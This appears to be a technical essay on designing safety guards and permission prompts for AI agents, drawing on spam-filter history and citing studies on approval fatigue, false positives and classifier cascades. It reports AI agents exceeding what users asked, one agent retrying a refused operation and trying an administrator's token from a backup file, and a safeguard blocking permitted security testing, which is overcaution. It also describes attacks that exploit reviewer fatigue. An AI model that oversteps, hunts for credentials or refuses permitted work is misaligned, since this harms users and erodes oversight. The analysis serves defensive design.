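People also added little to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through. They approved 800 of the 937 it blocked, which is worrying for any design that lets a person overrule repeated blocks. If these rates carried over to actions with no verdict, asking a person would be much closer to failing open than failing closed.

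There are good reasons to doubt that the study's results carry over exactly. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study and published the result to justify changing the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and may have assumed a paid exercise contained nothing harmful. The study also doesn't show how well people do when a guard prompts them only twice a day and reports that its classifier has failed. Because each tester saw one dangerous command, the study doesn't measure how often people would wrongly refuse harmless ones.

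Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode over manual approval, though they have different weaknesses. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

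Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the study, which measured people clicking through routine prompts, a different task from deliberately checking one important change.

### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

People were more careful in an independent experiment, but still not reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these.

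A second group in the same experiment had a role closer to that of a human fallback. A model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be happy for the assistant to ring the airport.

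A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that these rules required them to review. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a busier moment, even though it feels cautious to the person who writes it.

Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because more than a third of the actions they saw were excessive and the prompts described each one in plain words. In the running example, a reviewer who gets a random selection of actions would approve hundreds of harmless actions between harmful ones, which is much more like Anthropic's study.

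Developers' own accounts support the idea that people pay less attention to prompts than to code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The sample was not representative, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately.

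Many users eventually turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, as when it showed `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. All the reports involve damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

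### Ask people rarely and show them the effect

A guard that sends every action to a reviewer can be less safe than one that sends fewer, if the reviewer gets tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the guard sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Both rates are high because the test actions were deliberately difficult, and the benefit of sending fewer follows directly from the fatigue that Turan assumed. But that assumption is plausible, because Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session.

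In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding one harmful action with harmless requests. Fifty harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but the attack needed about 100 to succeed at all against a guard that sent 26%.

A classifier outage has a similar effect without any attacker. In the running example, 69 actions a minute would need a human decision, and people would be least careful when nothing else was checking the actions. A guard that refers actions to people therefore needs a cap on requests per person and a rule for any actions beyond that cap. Trying the other fallbacks first also reduces the number of requests.

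The requests that remain should go to someone who has information the guard lacks, such as whether the user meant the local branches or the shared ones. "This will delete 14 branches that other people use" is easier to judge than the command that deletes them. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a request when it describes something they care about.

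Finally, the person may be asleep or in a meeting. If nobody answers, the guard still has no verdict, so the request needs a deadline and an entry in the failure policy, just as every other component does.

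## Work out how false positives add up

In a guard with rules, a classifier and a backup, each component sometimes blocks a harmless action. A developer whose agent gets stuck is affected by the combined false positive rate, which can be several times the rate of any single component. A team that tests the components one at a time may miss this because each rate looks acceptable on its own.

### When any one check can block

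Under deny overrides, a harmless input gets through only if every check allows it. If the checks have false positive rates f₁ to fₙ and make their mistakes independently, the guard's false positive rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Five checks that each block 10% of harmless inputs together block 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of them. Five checks at 1% block 4.9%. When the rates are small, the total is close to their sum, so a team that will accept a 1% total from five checks can allow each one about 0.2%.

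Real checks are rarely independent. If the five checks at 10% all block the same harmless inputs, the total stays at 10%. If no two of them block the same input, it reaches 50%. In general, the total is at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of the rates. To find the actual total, the team has to run all the checks on the same harmless inputs and count the inputs that at least one check blocks.

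The formula for harmful inputs has the same shape. If the checks catch shares d₁ to dₙ of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ).

Five checks that each catch 60% would catch 99% between them, and with correlated misses the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Checks combine badly when their false positives are independent but their misses overlap. Suppose one check flags long commands, another flags unfamiliar web addresses, and a third flags encoded text. They will block different harmless inputs, so their false positive rates nearly add up. But all three will miss a short, plain command that deletes something the user wanted to keep, because none of them tests whether a command does what the user wanted.

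A single check often produces most of the false positives. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of a layered guard for AI agents on 50 ordinary development actions, such as installing packages and sending email. With the classifier active for every type of action, the guard blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier blocked 14 of these, a language model that reviewed actions in context blocked the other four, and the fixed rules blocked none. The classifier had been trained to recognise prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model with planted instructions), and an agent's file writes and web requests don't look much like its training text. Its confidence in its mistakes was 1.00, so a higher threshold would not have helped. In the default configuration, the types of action that the classifier tends to misjudge go straight to the language model, and the guard blocked none of the 50. With a sample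 this small, the true false positive rate could still be about 6%.

### When two checks have to agree

A guard can also require its checks to agree before it blocks an input. If two independent checks each flag 10% of harmless inputs, both flag only 1% of them, but the guard misses any harmful input that either check misses. With more checks, the designer can choose how many must flag an input before the guard blocks it. The table assumes five independent checks that each flag 10% of harmless inputs and 60% of harmful ones.

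| Objections needed to block | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8.1% | 91% |
| Three | 0.9% | 68% |
| Five | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Requiring two objections beats a single check on both measures, but nearly all of this benefit depends on the checks being independent. If the five checks were copies of each other, every row of the table would be 10% and 60%. If false positives tend to come in pairs, a guard that requires two objections can block up to 25% of harmless inputs, which is worse than using one check.

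Voting can also fail open when a check times out, which is easy to overlook. If a guard needs objections from both of its checks to block and one times out, code that simply counts objections will never block. The designer has to decide whether to count the missing vote as an objection or let the remaining check decide alone.

### What Anthropic's second stage does

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier blocks an action only if two stages, run in sequence, both flag it. The fast first stage answers with a single word and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully.

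| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions were dangerous things that Claude had actually tried to do in employees' sessions, beyond what the user had asked for.

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flagged 850 and the guard blocked 40, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. Out of every 100 overeager actions, the first stage flagged about 93 and the guard blocked 83, so the second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of those it received. By the same calculation, it wrongly cleared about 4% of the synthetic thefts it received.

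A second stage of this kind can only remove blocks, so it could not lower the miss rate. How much it raised the rate is much less certain. With 52 cases, 17% means nine misses, five or six more than in the first stage, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% figure is more certain, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, although the calls all came from Anthropic employees. The tests also used Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the one the classifier normally runs on now.

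In the running example, the second stage prevents about 8,050 false blocks a day and lets through about 10 more harmful actions. Under the decision rule, it is worth having as long as H is less than about 780 times B. If a wrong block wastes a minute, that limit is 13 hours of work per harmful action, and some actions would surely do more damage than that. A designer could therefore use only the first stage for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, and both stages for everything else. Using only the first stage for all actions would probably lead many users to switch the guard off, because with its 8.5% false positive rate, a task with 20 checked actions has an 83% chance of at least one false block.

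Anthropic uses a similar design to stop its chat models from giving dangerous help, for example with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute to examine the model's internal activity during every exchange and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. During a month of real traffic, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, so the later check must have cleared about 99% of the flagged exchanges. The final decision is a weighted average of the two scores, so a strong probe score still affects the outcome after escalation. Anthropic points out that the probe can be allowed to flag too much because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

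### Why most blocks can be wrong

In the running example, the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.4%, yet only about 17% of its blocks are correct. Each day it blocks about 400 harmless actions and 83 harmful ones, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

If b is the base rate, d the share of harmful inputs caught, and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

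bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The next table applies this to the two versions of Anthropic's classifier at different base rates.

| Base rate | Correct blocks, first stage alone | Correct blocks, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 10% | 55% | 96% |
| 50% | 92% | 99.5% |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic statement of this problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% are real. With a false alarm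 rate of one in 1,000, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises attacks. The same is true in the running example. If Anthropic's classifier missed nothing, the share of blocks that are correct would rise only from 17% to 20%. To reach 50%, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.08%, a fifth of its present level.

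In 2000, Axelsson expected that a security officer would learn to ignore all alarms if only a low share of them were real, and considered even 50% optimistic. The evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Anthropic's and Yan's results on permission prompts suggest that the concern was justified.

A guard can tolerate a lower share of correct blocks than an intrusion detector can, though, because nobody has to respond to each one. The low share becomes a problem when a block triggers something more serious. If a company suspended an agent's account after every block, five out of six suspensions would be wrong.

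Test sets usually contain far more harmful inputs than real traffic does, which makes this problem hard to see. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. It uses a language model with a list of the requests each agent should accept. In a test where about half the messages were attacks or off-topic requests, the guard wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of the attacks and off-topic requests. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut the wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised the false blocks to 8.2%. Accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 94.9%, so the change looks nearly neutral. If only 0.1% of messages were bad, however, the same change would block about 1,700 more harmless messages for every additional bad one it stopped.

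*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that 73% of a guard's blocks were correct on a test set of 29 drafts, many of them written to slip past the guard. It warns that this figure should not be read as a rate for real traffic. The published figures imply that the guard blocked four of 13 clean drafts. If that rate held in traffic where only 0.1% of drafts should be blocked, about 0.2% of the guard's blocks would be correct.

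### Why long tasks suffer most

An agent can take hundreds of checked actions in one task, and each one could be falsely blocked. If the false positive rate is f and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for several checks. When f is 0.4%, the chance is 8% for a task with 20 checked actions and 55% for one with 200. A task with 1,000 is almost certain to have a false block.

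A guard that fails closed also blocks harmless actions when the classifier returns no usable verdict. In the running example, this happens on 0.5% of calls and blocks about 500 harmless actions a day, more than the 400 that the classifier gets wrong. The combined false positive rate is about 0.9%, which raises the chance that a 200-action task is wrongly blocked at least once from 55% to 84%. Retrying each failed call once brings that chance back to about 55% if the failures are independent, so for this company a retry is an easier improvement than a better classifier.

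Long inputs can have the same effect. Uber keeps its guard fast by rejecting prompts above a size limit before they reach the classifier. These prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic, while Pal and colleagues report a false block rate below 1% in production. If the application treats an oversized prompt as blocked and most such prompts are harmless, the size limit stops more legitimate requests than the classifier does.

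False positives also cluster. The guard may make the same mistake 20 times on a project with an unusual deployment script and never make it on other projects. Clustering leaves the average for a 200-action task at 0.8 false blocks but concentrates them in fewer tasks, so fewer than 55% of tasks have any and some have several. A breakdown by project is more useful than the average to a team deciding whether to use the guard.

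Gusto, a payroll software company, found a classifier block in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions. This figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so it doesn't show that the classifier is useful or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic cites it as evidence of both. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, 10% of sessions with about 26 checked actions each would contain a block even if the agents never did anything harmful.

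A test with no false positives is weaker evidence for long tasks than it appears. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard for web applications that settles nearly 90% of its decisions with fixed rules and uses a language model for the rest. The guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests from a traffic generator, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false positive rate. If the true rate were that high, a task with 200 requests would have a 36% chance of at least one false block. To be reasonably confident that this chance is below 5%, the team would need to test about 12,000 harmless requests without a single block.

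### False positive rates on real traffic

Published false positive rates for guards in service are now fairly low. Anthropic reports 0.05% for chat and 0.4% for agent actions, and Uber reports under 1%. These figures all come from real use, though each company measured its own product. For comparison, the first version of Anthropic's chat safeguards raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%.

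False-positive rates are much higher on benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a compact guard model blocked 26.8% of harmless inputs across its tests. The rate depended heavily on the test set. When the model judged replies instead of requests, it blocked 4.3% of the harmless ones in one set and 56.3% in another. Benchmarks often include harmless text designed to resemble something dangerous, so they are useful for comparing guards but don't reliably predict how often users will see a block.

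False positive rates can vary widely with the kind of traffic, even outside benchmarks. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of the same guard blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, but at most 0.6% of queries that combined text with other media. A company should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before relying on anyone else's figure.

Averages can also hide users for whom the guard blocks almost everything. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. Users with ordinary coding or writing tasks would rarely have noticed the safeguards. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small snapshot by the unaffiliated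 tester seconds0, the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly successful attack gets only as far as this "safety margin". After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Whether that was a good trade depends on H. For help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, H is plausibly large enough to justify thousands of false blocks, but the same margin would be far too large in a guard against off-topic questions.

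### How one false block causes others

The formulas so far count each false block once, but an agent usually reacts to a block, and its reaction can cause more blocks. The simplest reaction is to retry. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate that refused destructive requests. The gate refused something in 5 of 90 steps, but it recorded 11 refusals because one agent tried the same operation seven times. In its final message, that agent listed an administrator's token from a backup file among the credentials it had tried.

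That refusal was correct, but an agent could easily react the same way to a mistaken one, and a guard should block a search of backup files for an administrator's token. A false positive can therefore turn a harmless task into a harmful one, and the log will show only the later blocks, which look justified.

Retries can also overload the classifier. In the running example, 400 false blocks a day are too few to do this. But suppose a bad update raises the false positive rate to 30%, and agents retry each blocked action ten times and are blocked every time. The 100,000 daily actions become about 400,000 calls, or 4.6 a second on average, and the classifier can handle only five. Calls then exceed its capacity at busy times and start to time out. If the guard fails closed, each timeout counts as a block and leads to more retries, so the overload can continue even after the team has fixed the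 update. Limiting retries of blocked actions prevents this.

Counters can turn a few false blocks into a stopped session. If mistakes were independent, a limit of three blocks in a row would almost never stop a harmless task, since the chance of falsely blocking any three given actions is 0.4% cubed, or about one in 16 million. However, an agent that has just been falsely blocked usually tries something similar, so the average rate alone understates the risk. If each of its next two attempts has a 50% chance of another block, a 200-action task has about an 18% chance of hitting the limit.

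False positives compound most slowly through training. If a team adds every blocked action to its training data as an example of harm, five out of six of those labels are wrong in the running example. The next version learns the old version's mistakes and makes them with more confidence, which produces more wrong labels. These errors are hard to discover later because a blocked action never runs, so it leaves no evidence that it was harmless. Mail filters that train automatically on their own results have the same risk.

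Uber's process breaks this loop in several places. A stronger model judges a sample of real interactions without being shown the guard's decision. Reviewers then decide the cases where the model and the guard disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. The results can lead to a proposed change in the guard's lists, but they never change the live policy automatically. A new version first runs alongside the old one without blocking anything, and a person has to approve it before it goes live. Pal and colleagues also warn that neither the share of requests a guard blocks nor its disagreement with another version is an estimate of its false positive rate.

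Finally, people who meet too many false blocks take their work elsewhere. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), an article in the German trade press, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in their own project. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then its cybersecurity safeguards stopped the work, although Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own. The developer finished the job with an open-weight model. This is a single case, but it shows a problem that a guard's own statistics miss, because the guard records no further false positives once the user has left. It also stops providing any protection.

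### Give a reason and another route

The harm from a false block depends largely on what the agent can do next. If every false block ended the task, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action would make 55% of 200-action tasks fail. If the agent can find another way 90% of the time, that share falls to 1 − (1 − 0.0004)²⁰⁰, or about 8%. Recovery at that rate helps as much as a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, without making the classifier miss more harmful actions.

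When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. Anthropic estimates that a false positive then usually adds a single retry. A specific reason makes the retry more likely to succeed. If the agent learns that the command would delete branches on a shared server, it can delete the local ones or ask which branches the user meant. If told only that the command failed, it will probably reword the command and try again.

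Giving reasons for a block also helps an attacker, or an agent set on a harmful result, learn where the boundary lies. A sensible compromise is to give the company's own agents detailed reasons, give strangers only a general category, and limit the number of attempts for both. The limit should count attempts at each result separately, so that repeated attempts at one action don't use up the allowance for an entire overnight job.

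The other route can be a weaker version of the same service. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model, so the user typically gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for a later model, in which users can also edit the message and try again. Anthropic charges for some refused requests to discourage coordinated attacks, but only in categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

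If a fallback causes users little inconvenience, a company can also start with a strict guard and relax it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly go through, but questions about professional virology and drug development still don't.

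A guard can't fall back on a weaker model for an agent's actions, but many actions have a reversible version. The guard can offer to move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or run a database change on a copy. A mistaken block then delays that action until someone confirms it, while the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

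## What spam filters do when a check fails or misfires

Mail filters have combined fixed rules with trained classifiers since the early 2000s. Much of the software is open source, so its settings, bug reports and developers' apologies are public. SpamAssassin, a free filter from the Apache Software Foundation, is a useful example because its manuals describe what happens after most kinds of failure, and because one of its fixed rules once misfired on many mail servers on the same day.

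### How SpamAssassin adds up the evidence

SpamAssassin uses weighted scoring, in which each matching rule adds or subtracts a set number of points. Its configuration manual gives a default threshold of 5.0, calls it "quite aggressive", and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider.

The classifier uses a message's words to estimate the probability that it is spam. SpamAssassin divides this probability into bands and gives each band its own points, which count toward the message's score in the same way as points from any other rule. In a sample report in MDaemon's *how to configure customized scores for spam assassin rules*, a probability above 99.9% adds 1.0 point, while a missing date adds 1.4.

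Software chose many of the default scores by fitting them to a collection of sorted mail. According to SpamAssassin's score file, the target was about one false positive in 2,500 good messages. Many rules have four scores, one for each combination of classifier on or off and network tests on or off. (Network tests query outside services, such as lists of known spam senders.)

The table shows scores for a message that opens with "Dear friend", offers money back, and comes from a server with no registered name. The rule scores are SpamAssassin's defaults with network tests on, but the classifier's 2.0 points are illustrative.

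| | Classifier works | Classifier switched off | Classifier on but returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DEAR_FRIEND` | 2.577 | 2.604 | 2.577 |
| `MONEY_BACK` | 1.232 | 2.486 | 1.232 |
| `RDNS_NONE` | 0.793 | 1.274 | 0.793 |
| Classifier | 2.0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 6.602 | 6.364 | 4.602 |
| Result | Spam | Spam | Not spam |

If an administrator switches the classifier off, SpamAssassin uses higher rule scores, and the rules alone catch the message. If the classifier is on but returns nothing, SpamAssassin still uses the lower rule scores meant for a working classifier and counts the missing classifier points as zero, so the message passes at 0.4 points below the spam threshold.

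In Apache Software Foundation's *PerMsgStatus.pm*, the routine that scores a message first checks whether SpamAssassin's classifier has become available and, if so, switches to the scores that assume it is available. The routine has no matching step for a classifier that has stopped working. Administrators can also have SpamAssassin print the classifier's probability in each message's headers. When there is no probability, the code prints 0.5, as though the classifier were undecided. A real 50% appears as 0.5000, but few people would think to look for that difference.

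### Errors, large messages and time limits

Mail servers often hand messages to SpamAssassin through a small client program called *spamc*. According to its manual, if the scan fails or takes more than ten minutes, spamc returns the message unaltered and reports success. The manual's term for this fail-open behavior is "safe fallback".

The option `-x` makes spamc return an error code instead, so that the mail server can keep the message and try again later. Adding `-X` marks an unavailable scanner as a temporary problem, since the mail server might otherwise reject the message permanently. But `-x` also stops spamc from trying a second scanning server when it can't reach the first, so an administrator who wants to fail closed loses that fallback.

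Scripts can also use spamc only to check whether a message is spam. The exit code is then 0 for both good mail and a failed scan, but a failed scan prints "0/0" in place of the score and threshold.

An early version of spamc could lose mail even when it passed messages through, which was supposed to prevent loss. SpamAssassin Bugzilla's *Bug 1697* reports that when spamc hit certain errors, such as running out of memory, the fallback could pass on an empty message. The bug's reporter thought a temporary failure would be saner.

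Spamc does not scan messages over 500 KB. It returns them with exit code 0, even with `-x`, and never uses its error code for oversized messages. Meyerhans (2025) warns in *spamc.README.Debian* that modern email exceeds this limit "fairly regularly" and suggests that most users raise it. An administrator on Virtualmin's forum noticed junk arriving without any SpamAssassin headers and traced it to this limit. The control panel showed the maximum size as "Unlimited", but spamc was applying its own limit.

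SpamAssassin has a separate time limit, 300 seconds by default. When the time runs out, it skips most of the remaining tests and compares the points so far with the usual threshold. Most rules add points, so an unfinished total is usually too low and the limit mostly fails open. SpamAssassin records the timeout as a match on a rule called `TIME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED`, which has a score near zero. An administrator who distrusts slow messages can give that rule a higher score.

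A single fixed rule can use up a spam filter's time limit. In the MIMEDefang mailing list thread *New errors following update to 2.85*, a user posted a log in which more than four minutes passed after one simple test before SpamAssassin hit its limit and skipped the remaining tests. The reply attributed the delay to a text pattern that probably made SpamAssassin try a huge number of ways to match the message.

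### Why mail can wait

Mail servers have a good alternative to failing open or closed. Postfix, a widely used mail server, can consult outside filters called milters while the sending server is still connected. Postfix's documentation lists four values for `milter_default_action`, the setting that controls what happens when a milter fails:

| Value | What the sending server is told | What happens to the message |
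|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Accepted | Postfix delivers it without that filter |
| `reject` | Refused permanently | The sender gets a failure notice |
| `tempfail` (default) | Refused for now | It waits on the sending server |
| `quarantine` | Accepted | It waits in a hold queue on the receiving server |

Temporary rejection works because SMTP, the protocol mail servers use, has separate reply codes for permanent and temporary failures. After a temporary failure, the sending server keeps the message and retries, usually for several days. Once the filter recovers, it scans the message on the next attempt. A short outage therefore lets no spam through, and B in the decision rule is only the harm from late mail.

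Other products handle failures differently. Danami's *Milter Settings* describes a product that sets the same Postfix option to `accept`, and Dr.Web's *[Milter] Section* describes a filter that rejects mail permanently after a scanning error. An administrator who installs either one may never learn that failures could be handled another way. Since version 3.0, Postfix has also allowed a separate setting for each milter, so a server can defer mail when its virus scanner is down and accept it when a less important filter is down.

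The filter has to answer while the sending server waits. The mail standard allows ten minutes for the final reply, but some senders give up sooner, and SpamAssassin's manual suggests limiting scans to about 50 seconds when the sender is waiting. If the receiving server takes too long and then accepts the message, the sender may already have disconnected without receiving the reply. In that case, it sends the message again, and the recipient gets two copies.

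If nobody fixes the problem behind a temporary refusal, the message eventually bounces. In *need ordb.org removed from Red Hat MX mail servers* (2008), from the Red Hat mailing list, a message sent on 7 April had bounced by 12 April. Red Hat's server had been refusing it temporarily because of a blocklist that had closed more than a year earlier.

The option to have the sending server retry later also disappears once the receiving server has accepted a message, because the sending server no longer has to keep a copy. A filter that runs at this stage, as spamc does when a user's delivery script calls it, can deliver the message, hold it, or send a failure notice to the message's claimed sender address, which spammers usually forge. Live chat and web forms also have no standard way to wait, and their users expect an answer within seconds and have to do any retrying themselves.

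### The date rule of 1 January 2010

Fixed rules can also misfire without raising an error. SpamAssassin 3.2 had a rule, `FH_DATE_PAST_20XX`, that was meant to catch mail dated far in the future. Its pattern, `20[1-9][0-9]`, matches every year from 2010 to 2099, so on 1 January 2010 the rule began to match practically all new mail.

People had known about the problem for over a year. *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* dates the first report to November 2008 and the fix to June 2009. But jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), by the developer who made the fix, explains that the fix went only into the development version. The developer forgot to copy it to the 3.2 branch, which people were running, and nobody else noticed.

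The rule added about 3.5 points to each message, which had the same effect as lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 1.5. For the first 13 hours of the year, the false positive rate was 2%, or 50 times the target in SpamAssassin's score file. The project then released a corrected rule through its update service. In *NOTICE*, O'Shea (2010) told users who didn't use that service to set the rule's score to zero. The corrected pattern matches 2020 and later, so it only postponed the fault by ten years, as a commenter complained in *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (joey, csamuel and ajross, 2010). The developer had expected the project to drop the rule well before then.

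A working classifier could make up for the bad rule. Schaetzl (2010) replied on a CentOS mailing list to a user whose message had scored 5.2 against a threshold of 5.0. The date rule had contributed 3.4 points and a subject line in capitals the other 1.8. No classifier band was among the matches, and a deduction of 0.3 points would have put the message below the threshold. Another user on the list reported no false positives that day, because the classifier had offset the points added by the date rule.

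Weighted scoring has a real advantage here, because the date rule would have blocked all mail if it had been a deny rule under deny overrides. A missing classifier can also make a filter stricter, as this case shows. When a missing component counts as zero, the filter fails open on messages the component would have penalised and fails closed on messages it would have cleared.

*Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam* (Romero, 2010) lists the rule's four scores, which range from 2.075 to 3.554. The scoring software had assigned them for version 3.2.0. They were high for such a crude rule, presumably because almost no good mail in the software's collection had a date of 2010 or later, which made a match look like excellent evidence of spam. The rule's pattern was fixed, but its learned weight was valid only until the end of 2009. The developer wanted the software to stop giving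 simple rules such high scores unless a person had vetted them, and also pointed out that a better-written rule already covered the same case.

### Blocklists that listed everyone

A DNS blocklist is a list of addresses that send spam or are likely to. Mail servers query it through the domain name system, the internet's directory. The query returns a record only if the sender's address is on the list. There is no standard response to indicate that a list has closed.

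ORDB, a list of mail servers that would relay messages for anybody, closed on 18 December 2006. For the next 15 months, queries to it timed out. Servers that treated a timeout as "not listed" carried on as normal, so their administrators had little reason to stop using the list. On 25 March 2008, ORDB began returning "listed" for every address. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reported that mail servers still relying on it immediately began to block all incoming mail.

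This was probably deliberate. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* explains that closed blocklists do this to get rid of traffic from servers that still query them. The operator of another list, quoted in *Status of vox.schpider.com*, shut it down in June 2006, found in 2008 that people were still querying it, and announced that it would answer "yes" to every query from 16 October 2009. A list can also start blocking everyone after its operator has gone. Goldsmith (2009), in *Check your email servers*, describes how a new company received the internet addresses once used by blackholes.us. It apparently grew tired of the old list's queries and set up a server that answered "yes" to all of them.

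Failing open kept mail moving when these lists closed, but it also hid the fault until the answers changed. If the timeouts had delayed mail, administrators would surely have removed ORDB in December 2006. An alert after a day without answers would have prompted them to do the same without delaying mail. Once a list returned "listed" for every address, queries no longer failed, but regularly querying an address that should never be on the list would have exposed the problem.

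The damage depended on how much authority each server gave the list. Many servers reject a message if any one list contains the sender, according to a reader's comment at SANS, a security training organisation, about false listings by another blocklist. In SpamAssassin, a listing only adds points. With the classifier and network tests on, a SpamCop listing adds 1.347 points and a listing on the PBL blocklist adds 3.335. If PBL listed everyone, the effect would be about as bad as the date rule's.

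Blocklists that are still running can cause the same problem when they refuse a query, for instance because a server has exceeded its free quota. A list can signal the refusal by returning a special record as an error code, but a mail server that treats any record as a listing will then reject everyone. SpamAssassin checks for particular codes and has separate rules for refusals, such as `RCVD_IN_ZEN_BLOCKED`, each worth 0.001 points. The report therefore shows that the list gave no verdict, and the total score is practically unaffected.

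Lists of trusted senders can fail in the opposite direction. A comment in SpamAssassin's score file warns that the trusted-sender list DNSWL returns positive answers to servers it considers abusive, so administrators have to enable its rules themselves. DNSWL's highest rating subtracts 5 points from a message's spam score, which is equal to the default spam threshold. A busy server that exceeded the query limit could therefore let most of its spam through.

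### Learning from its own decisions

SpamAssassin can train its classifier on the messages it has just scored. According to the manual for its automatic learning, the filter learns a message as good if it scores below 0.1 and as spam if it scores above 12.0. To be learned as spam, a message also needs at least 3 points from the headers and 3 from the body. The filter doesn't learn from messages that score in between, including those that only just count as spam.

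SpamAssassin decides whether to learn from a message using a score that excludes the classifier's own points, so the classifier can't directly reinforce its own mistakes. The score also excludes the user's lists of senders to allow or block. If a scan hits the time limit, SpamAssassin doesn't learn from that message.

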